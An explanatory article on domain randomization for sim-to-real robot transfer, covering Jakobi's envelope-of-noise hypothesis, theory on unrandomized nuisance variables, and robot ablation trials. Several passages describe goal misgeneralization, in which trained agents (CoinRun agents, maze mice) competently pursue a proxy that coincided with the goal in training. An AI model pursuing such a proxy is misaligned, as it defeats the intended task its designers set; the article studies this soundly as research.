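# Domain randomization and the nuisance variables its designers do not know about

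## What domain randomization is and where it came from

Domain randomization is a technique for training machine-learning systems, mostly robot controllers, in simulation. The system is trained in thousands of versions of a simulated world that differ in properties that ought not to matter, such as the colour of the table, the direction of the light or the friction of the floor. Engineers use simulation because trial-and-error learning on physical robots is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But every simulator is inaccurate in some ways. The mismatch between the simulated and physical worlds is called the reality gap, and using a simulation-trained controller in the physical world is called sim-to-real transfer.

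Suppose a simulated arm must pick up a cube using only a camera image. The simulator has one fixed lamp, so every image shows a hard black shadow to the right of the cube. The arm learns to find the black patch and close its gripper four centimetres to the left of it. This works every time in simulation. In a laboratory with diffuse ceiling light, the cube casts almost no shadow, and the arm may instead close its gripper beside a strip of black tape on the table.

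The position of the lamp is a nuisance variable, a property of the world that can change without changing what counts as success. The shadow is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts reward in training but may not elsewhere. If the arm flails in the laboratory, it has lost its skill, but if it glides to the tape and closes its gripper four centimetres to the left, it has kept the skill and is applying it to the wrong target. Researchers call this second outcome goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. In the standard demonstrations, which use the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran to the end whether or not the coin was there.

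The cube example is invented, but the reverse happened in a real experiment. In *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World* (2017), a robot arm learned entirely in simulation to pick up a cube and take it to a basket. The arm completed the task in 100% of the basic real-world tests after training with the full set of randomizations, but in only 19% after training in a simulator without shadows. The arm trained without shadows often grasped the cube, lifted it and lowered it again, possibly because the network mistook the cube's shadow for the cube.

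### The procedure

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice, in which engineers first build a simulator that roughly matches the real set-up. They then choose which of its parameters to vary and give each one a range. At the start of every episode (one attempt at the task), the program draws a new value for each parameter and builds a world from those values. The learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise its average score across these worlds.

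Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, write the objective as

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the controller, and ξ for one complete set of world parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients, time delays and surface appearance. J(θ, ξ) is the controller's expected total reward in world ξ, with later rewards counting for less. E is the average over worlds drawn from p(ξ), the distribution the designers chose. Ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator maximizes J(θ, ξ) for a single fixed ξ, and domain randomization adds only the average over ξ.

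Training on that average discourages reliance on spurious cues. In the cube example, to use made-up numbers, a controller that recognizes the cube by its shape might succeed 90% of the time wherever the lamp stands, while one that steers by the shadow might succeed 98% of the time with the lamp in its usual place and never otherwise. With a fixed lamp, training favours the shadow strategy. If the lamp instead takes one of eight positions at random in each episode, the shadow strategy works in only one episode out of eight and its average success rate falls to about 12%, so training favours the shape strategy.

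Changing only the lamp's position breaks the link between the cube and the right-hand side of its surroundings. If the shadow is still pure black in all of these worlds, however, a controller can find the cube by looking for pure black and searching along the edges of the black area.

Designers therefore have to decide what to vary. According to Muratore and colleagues, typical choices include the mass and shape of objects, friction and contact, motor delays, sensor noise, colours, lighting and camera position. They recommend starting with a small set based on prior knowledge, partly because the time needed to estimate the average grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the simulator unchanged by default.

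Most practitioners draw new values once per episode. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous theoretical justification for this habit, but they do give practical reasons. If a program resized the cubes in a stack at every time step, the cubes would drift apart or sink into each other, and the controller would train on movements that no real stack makes. Randomization is pointless if the ranges are too narrow, and the controller learns nothing if they are too wide. For years engineers set the ranges by hand. OpenAI automated this with automatic domain randomization (ADR), the algorithm behind *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). ADR generates a growing distribution of simulated worlds during training.

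A controller can cope with a varying world in two ways. It can be invariant, behaving the same whatever value the variable takes, as the shape-following arm does with the lamp. Or it can adapt, inferring the value during use and adjusting to it, as a walker might after one slippery step. Adaptation requires a record of recent events, which designers often supply by giving the network a memory.

The method is still in everyday use. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trains a humanoid robot in a simulator that redraws properties of the environment, the robot's body, its joints and its motor controller at each reset, and that shoves the robot at random every five seconds. *VLK* (2026) compares humanoid robots trained with and without visual randomization. Without it, the robot walked successfully in 41% of tests. Randomizing only the camera raised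 this to 48%, randomizing only the lighting raised it to 87%, and randomizing both raised it to 90%. The tests took place in simulation and varied the same two properties, so they measure the benefit of randomizing what designers already expect to change, but not how the robot copes with changes to anything else in the scene.

### Jakobi's argument of 1997

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, worked in evolutionary robotics. In this field, a program creates a population of small neural networks to control a robot, scores each on a task, and builds the next generation from the better ones with random changes. This takes a great many trials. One run on a real Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, took 65 hours to produce a controller that could move it around without collisions, so simulation was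 the obvious way to save time.

Controllers evolved in simulation can fail on a real robot if the simulator has too little noise or too much. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) described controllers evolved in three versions of a Khepera simulator, one with no noise, one with the amount measured on the real robot, and one with double that amount. In the noise-free version, one controller turned exactly ninety degrees every time and so circled the room forever without touching anything. The real robot's turns varied, so it strayed from the loop and ran into obstacles on one side, where its network did not respond to them. In the double-noise version, a light-seeking controller came to depend on the extra noise. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both its light sensors read just below the level needed to drive it forward, and only random noise pushed them above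 it. On the real robot, which had less noise, the same controller jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the light.

The researchers graded behaviour by eye and ran only five evolutions per condition for each task, so the averages they report deserve little weight. The two failures are still informative because the researchers could trace each to its mechanism. Nobody had intended perfect repeatability, or a particular excess of noise, to be a clue, but both were present in every trial, and evolution produced behaviour that relied on them.

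In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) turned this experience into a general argument. Every simulation leaves some things out and models the rest inaccurately. A designer should therefore begin by listing the interactions between robot and world that the desired behaviour will depend on, which Jakobi calls the base set. The parts of the simulation that model this set are its base set aspects, and they have a basis in reality. But a simulator must return some value for everything the robot can sense, including whatever the designer chose not to model, so arbitrary values and processes fill the gaps. Jakobi calls these the implementation aspects. They correspond to nothing in the real world, but a controller can still come to depend on them.

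Jakobi argues that a controller will work on the real robot if it depends only on base set aspects and tolerates the inaccuracies in them. The designer secures the first condition by varying every implementation aspect so much from trial to trial that a controller can score reliably only by ignoring them. Varying every base set aspect a little from trial to trial secures the second. If both conditions hold, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters for transfer. The drawback is that evolution may fail to find any controller that copes with so much variation.

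The amount and kind of noise added to everything outside the base set must change from trial to trial, because noise that is present in every trial is itself a reliable feature, as the light-seeking robot had shown.

Jakobi's example is a sensor that returns a value somewhere between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The interval is a fact about the world and belongs to the base set. The simulator still has to return a specific number, so the programmer has to choose how to generate it. The simulator could draw values from the whole interval or always return 7. Unless the real sensor's values are generated the same way, that choice is an implementation aspect, and a controller that relies on getting 7 will fail outside the simulator. If the method changes from trial to trial, the controller can rely only on the interval.

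Jakobi tested the method on two robots. The first was a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone on the robot from one side as it drove down the corridor, and it had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation represented the maze as two separate straight corridors, and the program moved the robot from one to the other at the moment of decision. At that moment, a robot in a real maze has the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there, so he made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall vary arbitrarily between trials. He also varied the width and length of the corridor, the robot's starting angle and the extent of the lit section. The real robot then succeeded in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors were all 13 to 23 centimetres wide.

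The second robot was a camera on a gantry, which had to tell a white triangle from a white square on a black wall and drive to the triangle. Controllers evolved on the physical robot managed this about 80% of the time under favourable light and failed completely under flashing lamps. Under those lamps, the camera recorded brightness values from 0 to 13 for the black walls and from 14 to 15 for the white shapes. Jakobi's simulation kept to these ranges but varied how values arose within them. With the lamps flashing, his controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials, and one of the five failures occurred while he was polishing the rails and blocking the light with his body.

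These are strong results for 1997, but the comparison with the earlier gantry controllers is imperfect because Jakobi had to adopt a different kind of network before anything would evolve in his simulation. He also did not test what would happen if he deliberately left an implementation aspect fixed. The experiments support the claim that randomization works when the designer has listed the implementation aspects well enough, but they do not show how a designer can know that the list is good enough.

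In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, the technical report that preceded the journal article, Jakobi writes that the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is "identifying what these aspects are in the first place". Some are obvious because the designer put them in to save effort, but most are by-products of the modelling, and he warns that these can be subtle and hard to spot. In the journal article, he also concedes that it may be very difficult to ensure that the random versions of a given aspect have nothing in common. He argues that, with enough variation, evolution will find it far easier to ignore the aspect than to discover what the versions share. This assumption about the search process is reasonable, but it applies only to aspects that the designer has already identified.

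The difficulty was small in his own simulators. The one for the T-maze had about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, so a careful person could check line by line which parts had any basis in reality. In a modern physics engine, parts with no such basis can go unnoticed in many more places. Muratore and colleagues note that engines differ even for rigid bodies, because of their coordinate representations, numerical solvers, and friction and contact models. Their list of the quantities that researchers typically randomize does not include solvers or coordinate representations.

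Jakobi had stated the problem of unlisted variables twenty years before the method became common in deep learning. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to his hypothesis and defines domain randomization as randomizing "non-essential aspects" of the training distribution. To apply this definition, someone must already have decided which aspects are non-essential. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) expressed the hope behind the modern version, that with enough variety in the simulator the real world may look like just another variation.

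### Three reasons why a variable escapes randomization

Sometimes the designers know about a variable and leave it fixed. Tobin and colleagues randomized textures, lights, camera position and much else, but they held the height of the simulated table constant because their system had to judge positions from a single image taken by an uncalibrated camera. The researchers in the cube-and-basket experiment also left out shadows deliberately. Because the designers already know about such variables, they can randomize them whenever they are willing to do the extra training.

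In other cases the designers know about a variable but cannot vary it. Tobin and colleagues mention gear backlash (the slack between the teeth of meshing gears), wear and tear, parts that bend, and fluid flow as effects that the physics simulators of the time did not capture. Because the simulator has no parameter to randomize for such an effect, engineers must either write new simulation code or use a substitute, such as random forces on the robot's body, and hope that a controller that can handle the substitute will also handle the real effect.

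Sometimes nobody knows that the variable exists. Jakobi's concession is about these unknown nuisance variables, which a bigger training budget or a better physics engine does not by itself reveal. The shadow in the opening example is one if no one on the team has noticed that the lamp never moves. Teams usually discover such a variable only after the robot fails. In this case, somebody watches the real robot reach for the tape, works out why, and adds the lamp to the list.

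Muratore and colleagues observe that the details of randomization are crucial and that researchers rarely discuss them. If a published list of randomized properties omits one, a reader may have no way of knowing whether the designers left it out on purpose or never noticed it.

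## What theory says about variables that are not randomized

Whether a controller can learn the right feature when nobody has varied the wrong one is partly a matter of logic, as a model with three variables shows. Let G be the goal feature, which success depends on. In the cube example, G could be the side of the table, left or right, where the cube lies. Let Z be a nuisance variable that the designers randomize, such as the colour of the table. Let U be a nuisance variable that they do not randomize and that equals G in every training episode, such as the side on which the image is darkest. U could be one of Jakobi's implementation aspects that the designer failed to spot.

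The arm earns a reward of 1 for reaching to side G and 0 otherwise. Compare two policies (rules that turn observations into actions), one that reaches to side G and one that reaches to side U. Because U equals G in every training episode, both policies make the same movement and earn the same reward, so

J(follow G) = J(follow U) = 1, whatever the distribution of Z.

Randomizing Z eliminates policies that depend on the colour of the table. But neither going from three table colours to three million nor collecting more episodes separates G from U, because the two policies score the same in every episode. A policy that follows G on red tables and U on blue ones also gets a perfect score. The learning algorithm may still settle on G, perhaps because its network detects shapes more readily than dark patches. In that case the preference comes from the design of the network and the algorithm, and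 with another design the algorithm could settle on U.

### When the two features sometimes disagree

Suppose now that U differs from G in a fraction e of episodes. Then N episodes contain eN counterexamples on average. With e = 1% and N = 1,000, the average is 10, and the chance of getting none is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With e = 0.1% and the same N, the average is 1, and the chance of getting none is about 37%.

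Ten counterexamples prove that U is not the goal, but they may not change what the arm learns, because the policy that follows U still scores 99%. If training stops a percentage point short of the best possible score, the arm can end up with either that policy or the one that follows the goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy whose average score is within a tolerance of the best, without assuming which one. If the share of training worlds that separate the true goal from a proxy is no larger than the tolerance, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the true goal. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

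Their experiments suggest that it is common. In a maze game where a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, domain randomization produced mice that went to the corner unless roughly 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, the threshold was about 1%. The program generated new mazes throughout training, so longer training meant more counterexamples. But in the dish game, much longer training lowered the threshold only slightly. The share of counterexamples seems to matter more than the count, so the figure of 10 in 1,000 is less reassuring than it looks.

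A more hopeful result concerns training that minimizes a policy's worst regret instead of maximizing its average reward. A policy's regret in a given world is the gap between its expected reward and the best expected reward possible there. During training, an adversary picks the worlds where the policy's regret is highest. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that any policy within a given tolerance of the minimax optimum is within that same tolerance of the best true reward, under every distribution over the worlds the simulator can produce.

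This works without anyone having to name the corner, which is a real gain over choosing nuisance variables by hand. But the simulator must be able to produce worlds that separate the goal from the proxy, and the reward must be correct in those worlds. If U equals G in every world the simulator can build, the policy that follows U has zero regret in all of them, so regret gives the adversary no basis for choosing among them. In the experiments, adversaries could not help if they could only replay mazes from a generator that never separated the goal from the proxy, but an adversary that edited mazes at random could help if its edits could separate them.

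### Randomizing a nuisance on paper

In supervised learning, where a model predicts a label from an input, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give an exact description of what randomizing a nuisance should achieve. Write x for the input, y for the label and z for the nuisance. Their nuisance-randomized distribution is

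p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) · p_tr(z) · p(y),

where p_tr is the training distribution. The formula keeps the way that label and nuisance together produce an input, and it keeps how often each label and each nuisance value occurs, but it makes label and nuisance independent. If cows usually stand on grass and penguins on snow, then under p⊥ either animal is as likely as the other to appear on either background.

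A simulator can sample from this distribution by drawing z without regard to y. Someone with a fixed dataset can imitate it by giving each example the weight p(y) / p_tr(y | z). In the model above, with two equally likely sides and e = 1%, an ordinary episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and a counterexample gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. This corrects the imbalance, but in a set of 1,000 episodes with ten counterexamples, half of the training signal now comes from those ten. When e is zero, there are no counterexamples to reweight, and Puli and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that every nuisance value can occur with every label. Computing the weights also requires a record of z for each example, so it is impossible for a variable that nobody has noticed.

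Even a properly randomized nuisance z can cause errors if the input contains features that mix it with the label y. The brightness of an object in a photograph, for example, depends on both its paint and the lamp. Suppose that one measurement is roughly y + z and another is roughly y − z. Under p⊥ both correlate positively with y, so a model will use both. If z later shifts to about −2y, the first measurement becomes roughly −y and correlates negatively with y. Adding the two measurements cancels z, and the researchers' method looks for representations with this property, but z must be known to find them.

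Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that some knowledge from outside the training data is necessary. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions, differing only in how nuisance and label are related, on which the algorithm can fail. Given inputs and labels from one member, it does no better than a coin toss on some other member, even though a predictor built from the nuisance-randomized distribution is 90% accurate on every member.

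The proof uses two families that share a training distribution but differ in which feature is the nuisance. No single model can beat chance throughout both families, and it is impossible to tell from the training data which family they came from. The same problem arises with G and U. If they always agree in the training data, the data are equally consistent with G being the goal while U will drift and with U being the goal while G will drift.

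This is a worst-case result, and the outside knowledge can take several forms. It can be a label for the nuisance in each example, several datasets in which the correlation differs, or knowledge of what does matter. For the last case, the same paper proposes destroying the meaningful part of the input, for example by shuffling patches of an image so that no animal shape survives, and training a model on what remains. If that model predicts better than chance, it must be using nuisances, and a second model can learn to avoid them. The designers don't need to list the nuisances, but they need to know how to destroy the meaning of an image while leaving its nuisances intact.

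The effect of randomization also depends on what the learner predicts. Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, model an image as generated from relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, which the simulator draws independently. If the label does not depend on the irrelevant properties, an optimal predictor can ignore them, which the researchers prove for networks that process the two kinds of property separately. They then examine a popular method that learns without labels by matching an early frame of a video to a later frame of the same video. If the simulator picks one random texture per video, both frames share it, so the texture helps to identify the match. Randomization then creates a spurious cue, even though the designers chose the variable and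 varied it widely. The researchers fix this by rendering the later frame with newly drawn textures and lighting.

### A variable that never changes counts as content

Many image models learn to give two altered copies of the same photograph the same internal representation. A program makes the copies by cropping, flipping or recolouring the photograph, but people choose what to vary, as they do in domain randomization.

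von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, suppose that hidden variables of two sorts generate each image. Content stays the same between an image and its altered copy, and style may change. They prove that a network trained to match the copies, while also spreading its representations out as much as possible, ends up with a representation that holds all the information about content and nothing else. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization, the right number of content variables, and a smooth, reversible process that turns hidden variables into images. Every combination of hidden values must have some chance of occurring. Every style variable must also have some chance of changing, although it need not change alone.

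The last condition determines whether the network keeps U. A variable that the alterations never change is content by definition, whatever the designers think of it, so the theorem guarantees that the network keeps it. The researchers themselves warn that the choice of alterations implicitly determines what is content and what is style, and they urge care in fields such as medical imaging. A controller that uses such a representation could therefore use U. If U always equals G, some combinations of their values never occur, so the theorem no longer applies. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the two variables, so it makes no sense to ask which of them the network has kept.

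Their experiment with rendered objects from seven classes illustrates this. When small crops were the only alteration, the background colour never changed, and the representation predicted it perfectly, with a score of 1.00. For the object's class it scored 0.14, about what guessing would give. When the program also distorted colours, the background score fell to 0.02 and the class score rose to 1.00. According to the theorem, the network should have kept both class and background in the first case, since neither changed. Instead it kept only the background, which was easier, and lost the class information that people wanted. An unvaried nuisance can therefore do more harm in a real network than the idealized theorem implies.

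The experiments also showed that altering an image often changes several hidden variables together, which can violate the condition on style. For instance, a program might always dim the lamp by the amount that it raises the camera's sensitivity. Both would then vary widely but the brightness of the image would not, and this is the kind of shared feature that worried Jakobi.

### Why a thousand environments can count as one

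Some researchers have tried to find stable features by comparing environments instead of averaging over them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed the best-known method of this type. The learner receives data from several labelled environments and looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. A feature whose relation to the label shifts between environments should fail this test.

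Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs. In their model, each label produces some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and some environmental features, whose average values differ between environments. All features have bell-shaped noise, and the learner has unlimited data from every environment. If inputs are a linear function of the features, the method succeeds when there are more environments than environmental features, barring degenerate cases. If the number of environments is equal or smaller, the best solution by the method's own criterion relies on environmental features.

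An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose there are two environmental features, background greenness and picture brightness, with equal noise. For cows, their average values are 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second. For the other animal, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both environments, so it passes the test. In a new environment where the averages for cows are −2 and −2, the sum indicates the wrong animal. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same average in all three. With 100 environmental features, the learner would need 101 environments.

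Domain randomization can produce a new environment for every episode, but the count assumes that the environments differ in every environmental feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the degenerate exceptions have probability zero if nature draws all the environmental parameters from a continuous distribution. A simulator with one parameter fixed does not meet that condition, so it can be one of the exceptions. A thousand draws of Z provide a thousand environments for ruling out Z but only one for ruling out U, so U counts as invariant by the method's own test.

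The original paper, *Invariant Risk Minimization*, reports that two training environments were often enough in experiments. Its guarantee requires a number that grows with the size of the representation, which the paper acknowledges is pessimistic, and covers only the linear case. For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data and comes very close to satisfying the method's criterion. In environments far enough from the training ones, however, it uses every correlation, as an ordinary model does, and is almost always wrong if those correlations reverse. They do not show that training will find this predictor. Learners can avoid the problem if the training environments roughly cover the space of possible ones, but ordinary training on average loss should then work just as well. Domain randomization is ordinary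 training on average loss, so its success depends on that coverage.

### Guarantees inside the simulated family

Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues address coverage in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They define the sim-to-real gap as the highest reward any policy could earn in the real world minus the reward the simulation-trained policy earns there. They bound this gap for an ideal version of domain randomization that uses no real data and finds the policy with the highest average reward over a family of simulators.

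In one step of their proof, the bound on the gap grows with the number of simulators in the family. Suppose there are M simulators, and some policy loses at most C in each one compared with the best policy for that simulator. The domain-randomized policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C and its total loss is at most MC. Losses cannot be negative, so its loss in any one simulator is also at most MC. If one of the simulators matches the real world, the gap is therefore at most MC.

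The rest of the proof involves finding a good policy for comparison, one with a memory that can work out which simulator it is in. When the simulators in the family differ clearly from one another, the resulting bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in the task. Without clear differences, it grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step still shrinks as the task gets longer. No policy can avoid growth of this order in the worst case. The proofs also assume that the robot can reach any state from any other in a limited time, which excludes irreversible accidents.

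All of this requires the real world to be a member of the family. For finite families, the average doesn't include the policy's loss in a world outside the family, so the argument doesn't limit that loss. In the G and U model, U equals G in every simulator, so the policy that follows U loses nothing in any of them, but it loses everything in a real world where U and G differ. For infinite families, such as those with a continuous range of friction values, Chen and colleagues again assume that the real world is in the family, and also that the policy gets similar rewards in similar simulators near the real world. The main term of their bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world, so the bound becomes useless as this probability approaches zero.

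The same term shows why designers cannot randomize everything over very wide ranges. If each of ten parameters independently has a one in ten chance of landing near its real value, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Robots may do much better than the bound, but the guarantee becomes very weak as the number of parameters grows.

Theory from 2025 and 2026 has improved results within the family of simulators that the parameters can produce. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a variant that first fits the distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the real system. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as recordings accumulate. This addresses the problem of overly wide ranges, but they too assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real world. They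 also assume that the fitted mixture of simulators gives every recorded event a probability above some fixed minimum. Engineers could use this second assumption as a partial check. If a recording contains an event that no setting of the simulator can produce, the family is missing something, although engineers cannot tell from the recording what it is.

A domain-randomized policy can break a safety limit in the real world even when every simulator in the family is arbitrarily close to reality. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which one action earns the most reward, and training selects it under every possible distribution over the simulators. That action breaks the limit in the real world, and domain randomization cannot learn the only safe policy. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small unmodelled difference can matter when the requirement is a hard limit instead of a good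 average.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarizes the theory of domain randomization as the bounds by Chen and colleagues, the consistency proofs by Fickinger and colleagues, and a 2025 result on how efficiently the method uses data in linear systems. These newer results make better use of a family that designers have already specified. The minimax-regret theorem also removes the need to know which worlds within the family are important, but it does not extend the family either.

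### Moving the goal instead of the scenery

R. A. Fisher, the British statistician who made randomization a standard part of agricultural field trials in the 1920s and 1930s, faced a similar problem. A farmer who puts fertilizer on the best-drained plots cannot tell whether the fertilizer or the drainage improved the crop. Fisher assigned the fertilizer to plots by lot, rather than listing drainage, shade and every other property of the soil and varying each one. The assignment then had no systematic connection with any property the plots already had, including properties nobody had thought to measure.

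The equivalent in a simulator is to randomize G itself. Let W stand for everything about a world that is fixed before the program places the goal, including the walls, the lamp, the scratches on the table and any quirks of the software. If the program then places the goal using a random number that does not depend on W, G is independent of W and of everything computed from W. This samples from what Puli and colleagues call the nuisance-randomized distribution, for every nuisance in W at once, including those the designers do not know about. Randomizing the nuisances instead removes only the dependence between G and the nuisances the designers listed.

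In the maze game, the corner is already there when the cheese is placed, so placing the cheese at random breaks the link between them. This works even if the designer never suspected that corners were a problem.

Placing the goal at random does not separate it from the things it causes. A program can place the cube anywhere on the table, and its shadow will still lie beside it, because the cube and the lamp together cause the shadow. If a maze generator first places the cheese and then puts a dish underneath, moving the cheese moves the dish. To break these ties, designers have to vary the effect separately, by moving the lamp or by sometimes leaving out the dish, which they can do only if they know about the effect. Randomizing such nuisances therefore complements random placement of the goal, which deals with background features that designers have not noticed.

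Features that are randomized independently can still be correlated by chance in a particular set of worlds. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or right in each of ten training worlds, and that the worlds have 1,000 other two-valued features, each set by an independent fair coin flip in each world. Any one of these features has a 1/1,024 chance of matching the goal in all ten worlds, so on average about one will. With twenty worlds, the expected number drops to about 0.001. The problem soon disappears if the simulator builds a new world for each episode, but it may persist if training uses a small, fixed set of levels.

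Random placement also removes useful information. Cups are usually on tables and in cupboards, but a robot trained with cups in random places does not learn to look there first. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise note that style may be worth keeping for a particular task if its correlation with the answer will last.

Above all, the designer has to be able to identify the goal feature and move it, and the reward has to move with it. This is easy for a coin, a cube or a piece of cheese, but much harder when success is a property of the whole outcome. The designer of a towel-folding robot can scatter towels at random, but "neatly folded" is not an object, so a program cannot place it at random independently of the rest of the scene.

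## Robot trials with ranges set by hand

Engineers cannot prove in advance that the real world falls within the range of worlds their simulator produces, so they test the trained system on a robot and count its successes. Several early teams also retrained their systems with one kind of randomization removed. Their results show how much leaving out a variable hurts performance, at least when the designers know which one they left out.

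### Finding objects in photographs

Tobin and colleagues used only computer-rendered pictures to train neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. The objects were eight plain shapes, including a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism. Each training picture showed the target in a new position among up to ten distractors, objects the network had to ignore. They also randomized the texture of every surface, the number and position of the lights, the camera's position, angle and field of view, and the noise in the image. Each texture was a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard. Because the target's colour was random, the network could recognize it only by shape and size.

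The test set consisted of 480 real photographs, 60 for each shape. The target stood alone in a third of them, had distractors around it in another third, and was also partly hidden by another object in the rest. The team did not control the lighting and left tape and cables on the floor. The networks located the objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm then used two of the most accurate detectors to pick up objects in increasingly cluttered scenes, and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. With a detector for a tin of Spam, it succeeded in 9 of 10, although the surrounding groceries had never appeared in training.

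Varied textures were essential. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. With 1,000 combinations, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, so at this scale new textures helped more than new object positions.

The team then removed one ingredient of the training at a time. The table gives the average error on real photographs in centimetres.

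| Left out of training | Target alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera variation | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of the training images raised the error from 1.3 to 1.5 cm on a tidy table, which is well within the spread of the measurements, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on a cluttered one. A likely explanation is that when a training image contains only one object, the network can locate the cone by finding anything that stands on the table. A team that had forgotten about distractors would have noticed this only by testing on photographs with several objects, as this team did.

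Leaving out camera variation had a much smaller effect, raising the error with distractors from 1.8 to 2.4 cm. But the real camera stayed in one place for all 480 photographs, so this figure measures the effect of one small mismatch between the real and simulated cameras. The error might have risen more if someone had moved the camera between photographs. Leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

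How much forgetting a variable hurts performance therefore depends on the variable and on the test. This kind of experiment removes variables from the randomization, so it can only test variables the designers had listed.

### A table that never changes height

Tobin and colleagues deliberately held the height of the table constant. In their simulator, each point in the image of the table top corresponds to one point on the table, so a detector can convert image positions directly into positions on the table. The conversion is correct only for a table of that height.

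The researchers reported no failure from this, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose the camera looks down at 45 degrees and somebody raises the table by 5 cm. The object then appears where an object 5 cm farther from the camera would have appeared on the old table. A detector that relies on a constant table height would misplace the object by about 5 cm, more than three times its usual error. It would also report the old height, because the height coordinate it outputs hardly varied in training.

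The object's apparent size is a clue to the change. At the distances in the test photographs, the object would look about 7 to 10% larger than one at the mistaken position. A detector that had learned to compare an object's size with its position in the image could correct the error, but position alone was enough in training, so the network did not need to learn the comparison. Photographs of objects on a single table cannot show whether it did.

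In another OpenAI project later that year, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the same property, varying the height of a simulated table between 73 and 77 cm. Their robot got the positions of objects from a motion-capture system, so the table's height created no ambiguity for a camera. Whether designers keep a property constant can depend on what is convenient for the task.

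### Randomizing the physics

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on the table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, and the mass and friction of the puck. The ranges were wide, with masses from a quarter to four times the default. They also added sensor noise and varied the time between actions as a simple substitute for delays in the real controller. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

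On the real arm, a network with a memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A network with neither memory nor randomized training failed in all ten of its trials, and one with randomized training but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12. Randomization thus made a large difference even without memory. The researchers then trained networks with memory while holding one property fixed or leaving out the noise:

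- With a constant time between actions, the success rate fell to 29%.
- Without sensor noise, it fell to 25%.
- With constant masses for the parts of the arm, it fell to 64%.
- With constant puck friction, it fell to 48%.

Each figure comes from 12 to 27 trials, enough to show that the first two omissions seriously hurt performance but not to rank all four reliably. Delay and noise had the largest effects, though they may seem minor compared with the mass of the arm.

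The researchers also taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which reduced friction and changed how the puck touched the table. The arm succeeded in 91% of these trials, although the training simulations had not included a packet. It probably helped that the packet changed the puck's motion much as a change in friction would, and the simulated friction had varied fiftyfold.

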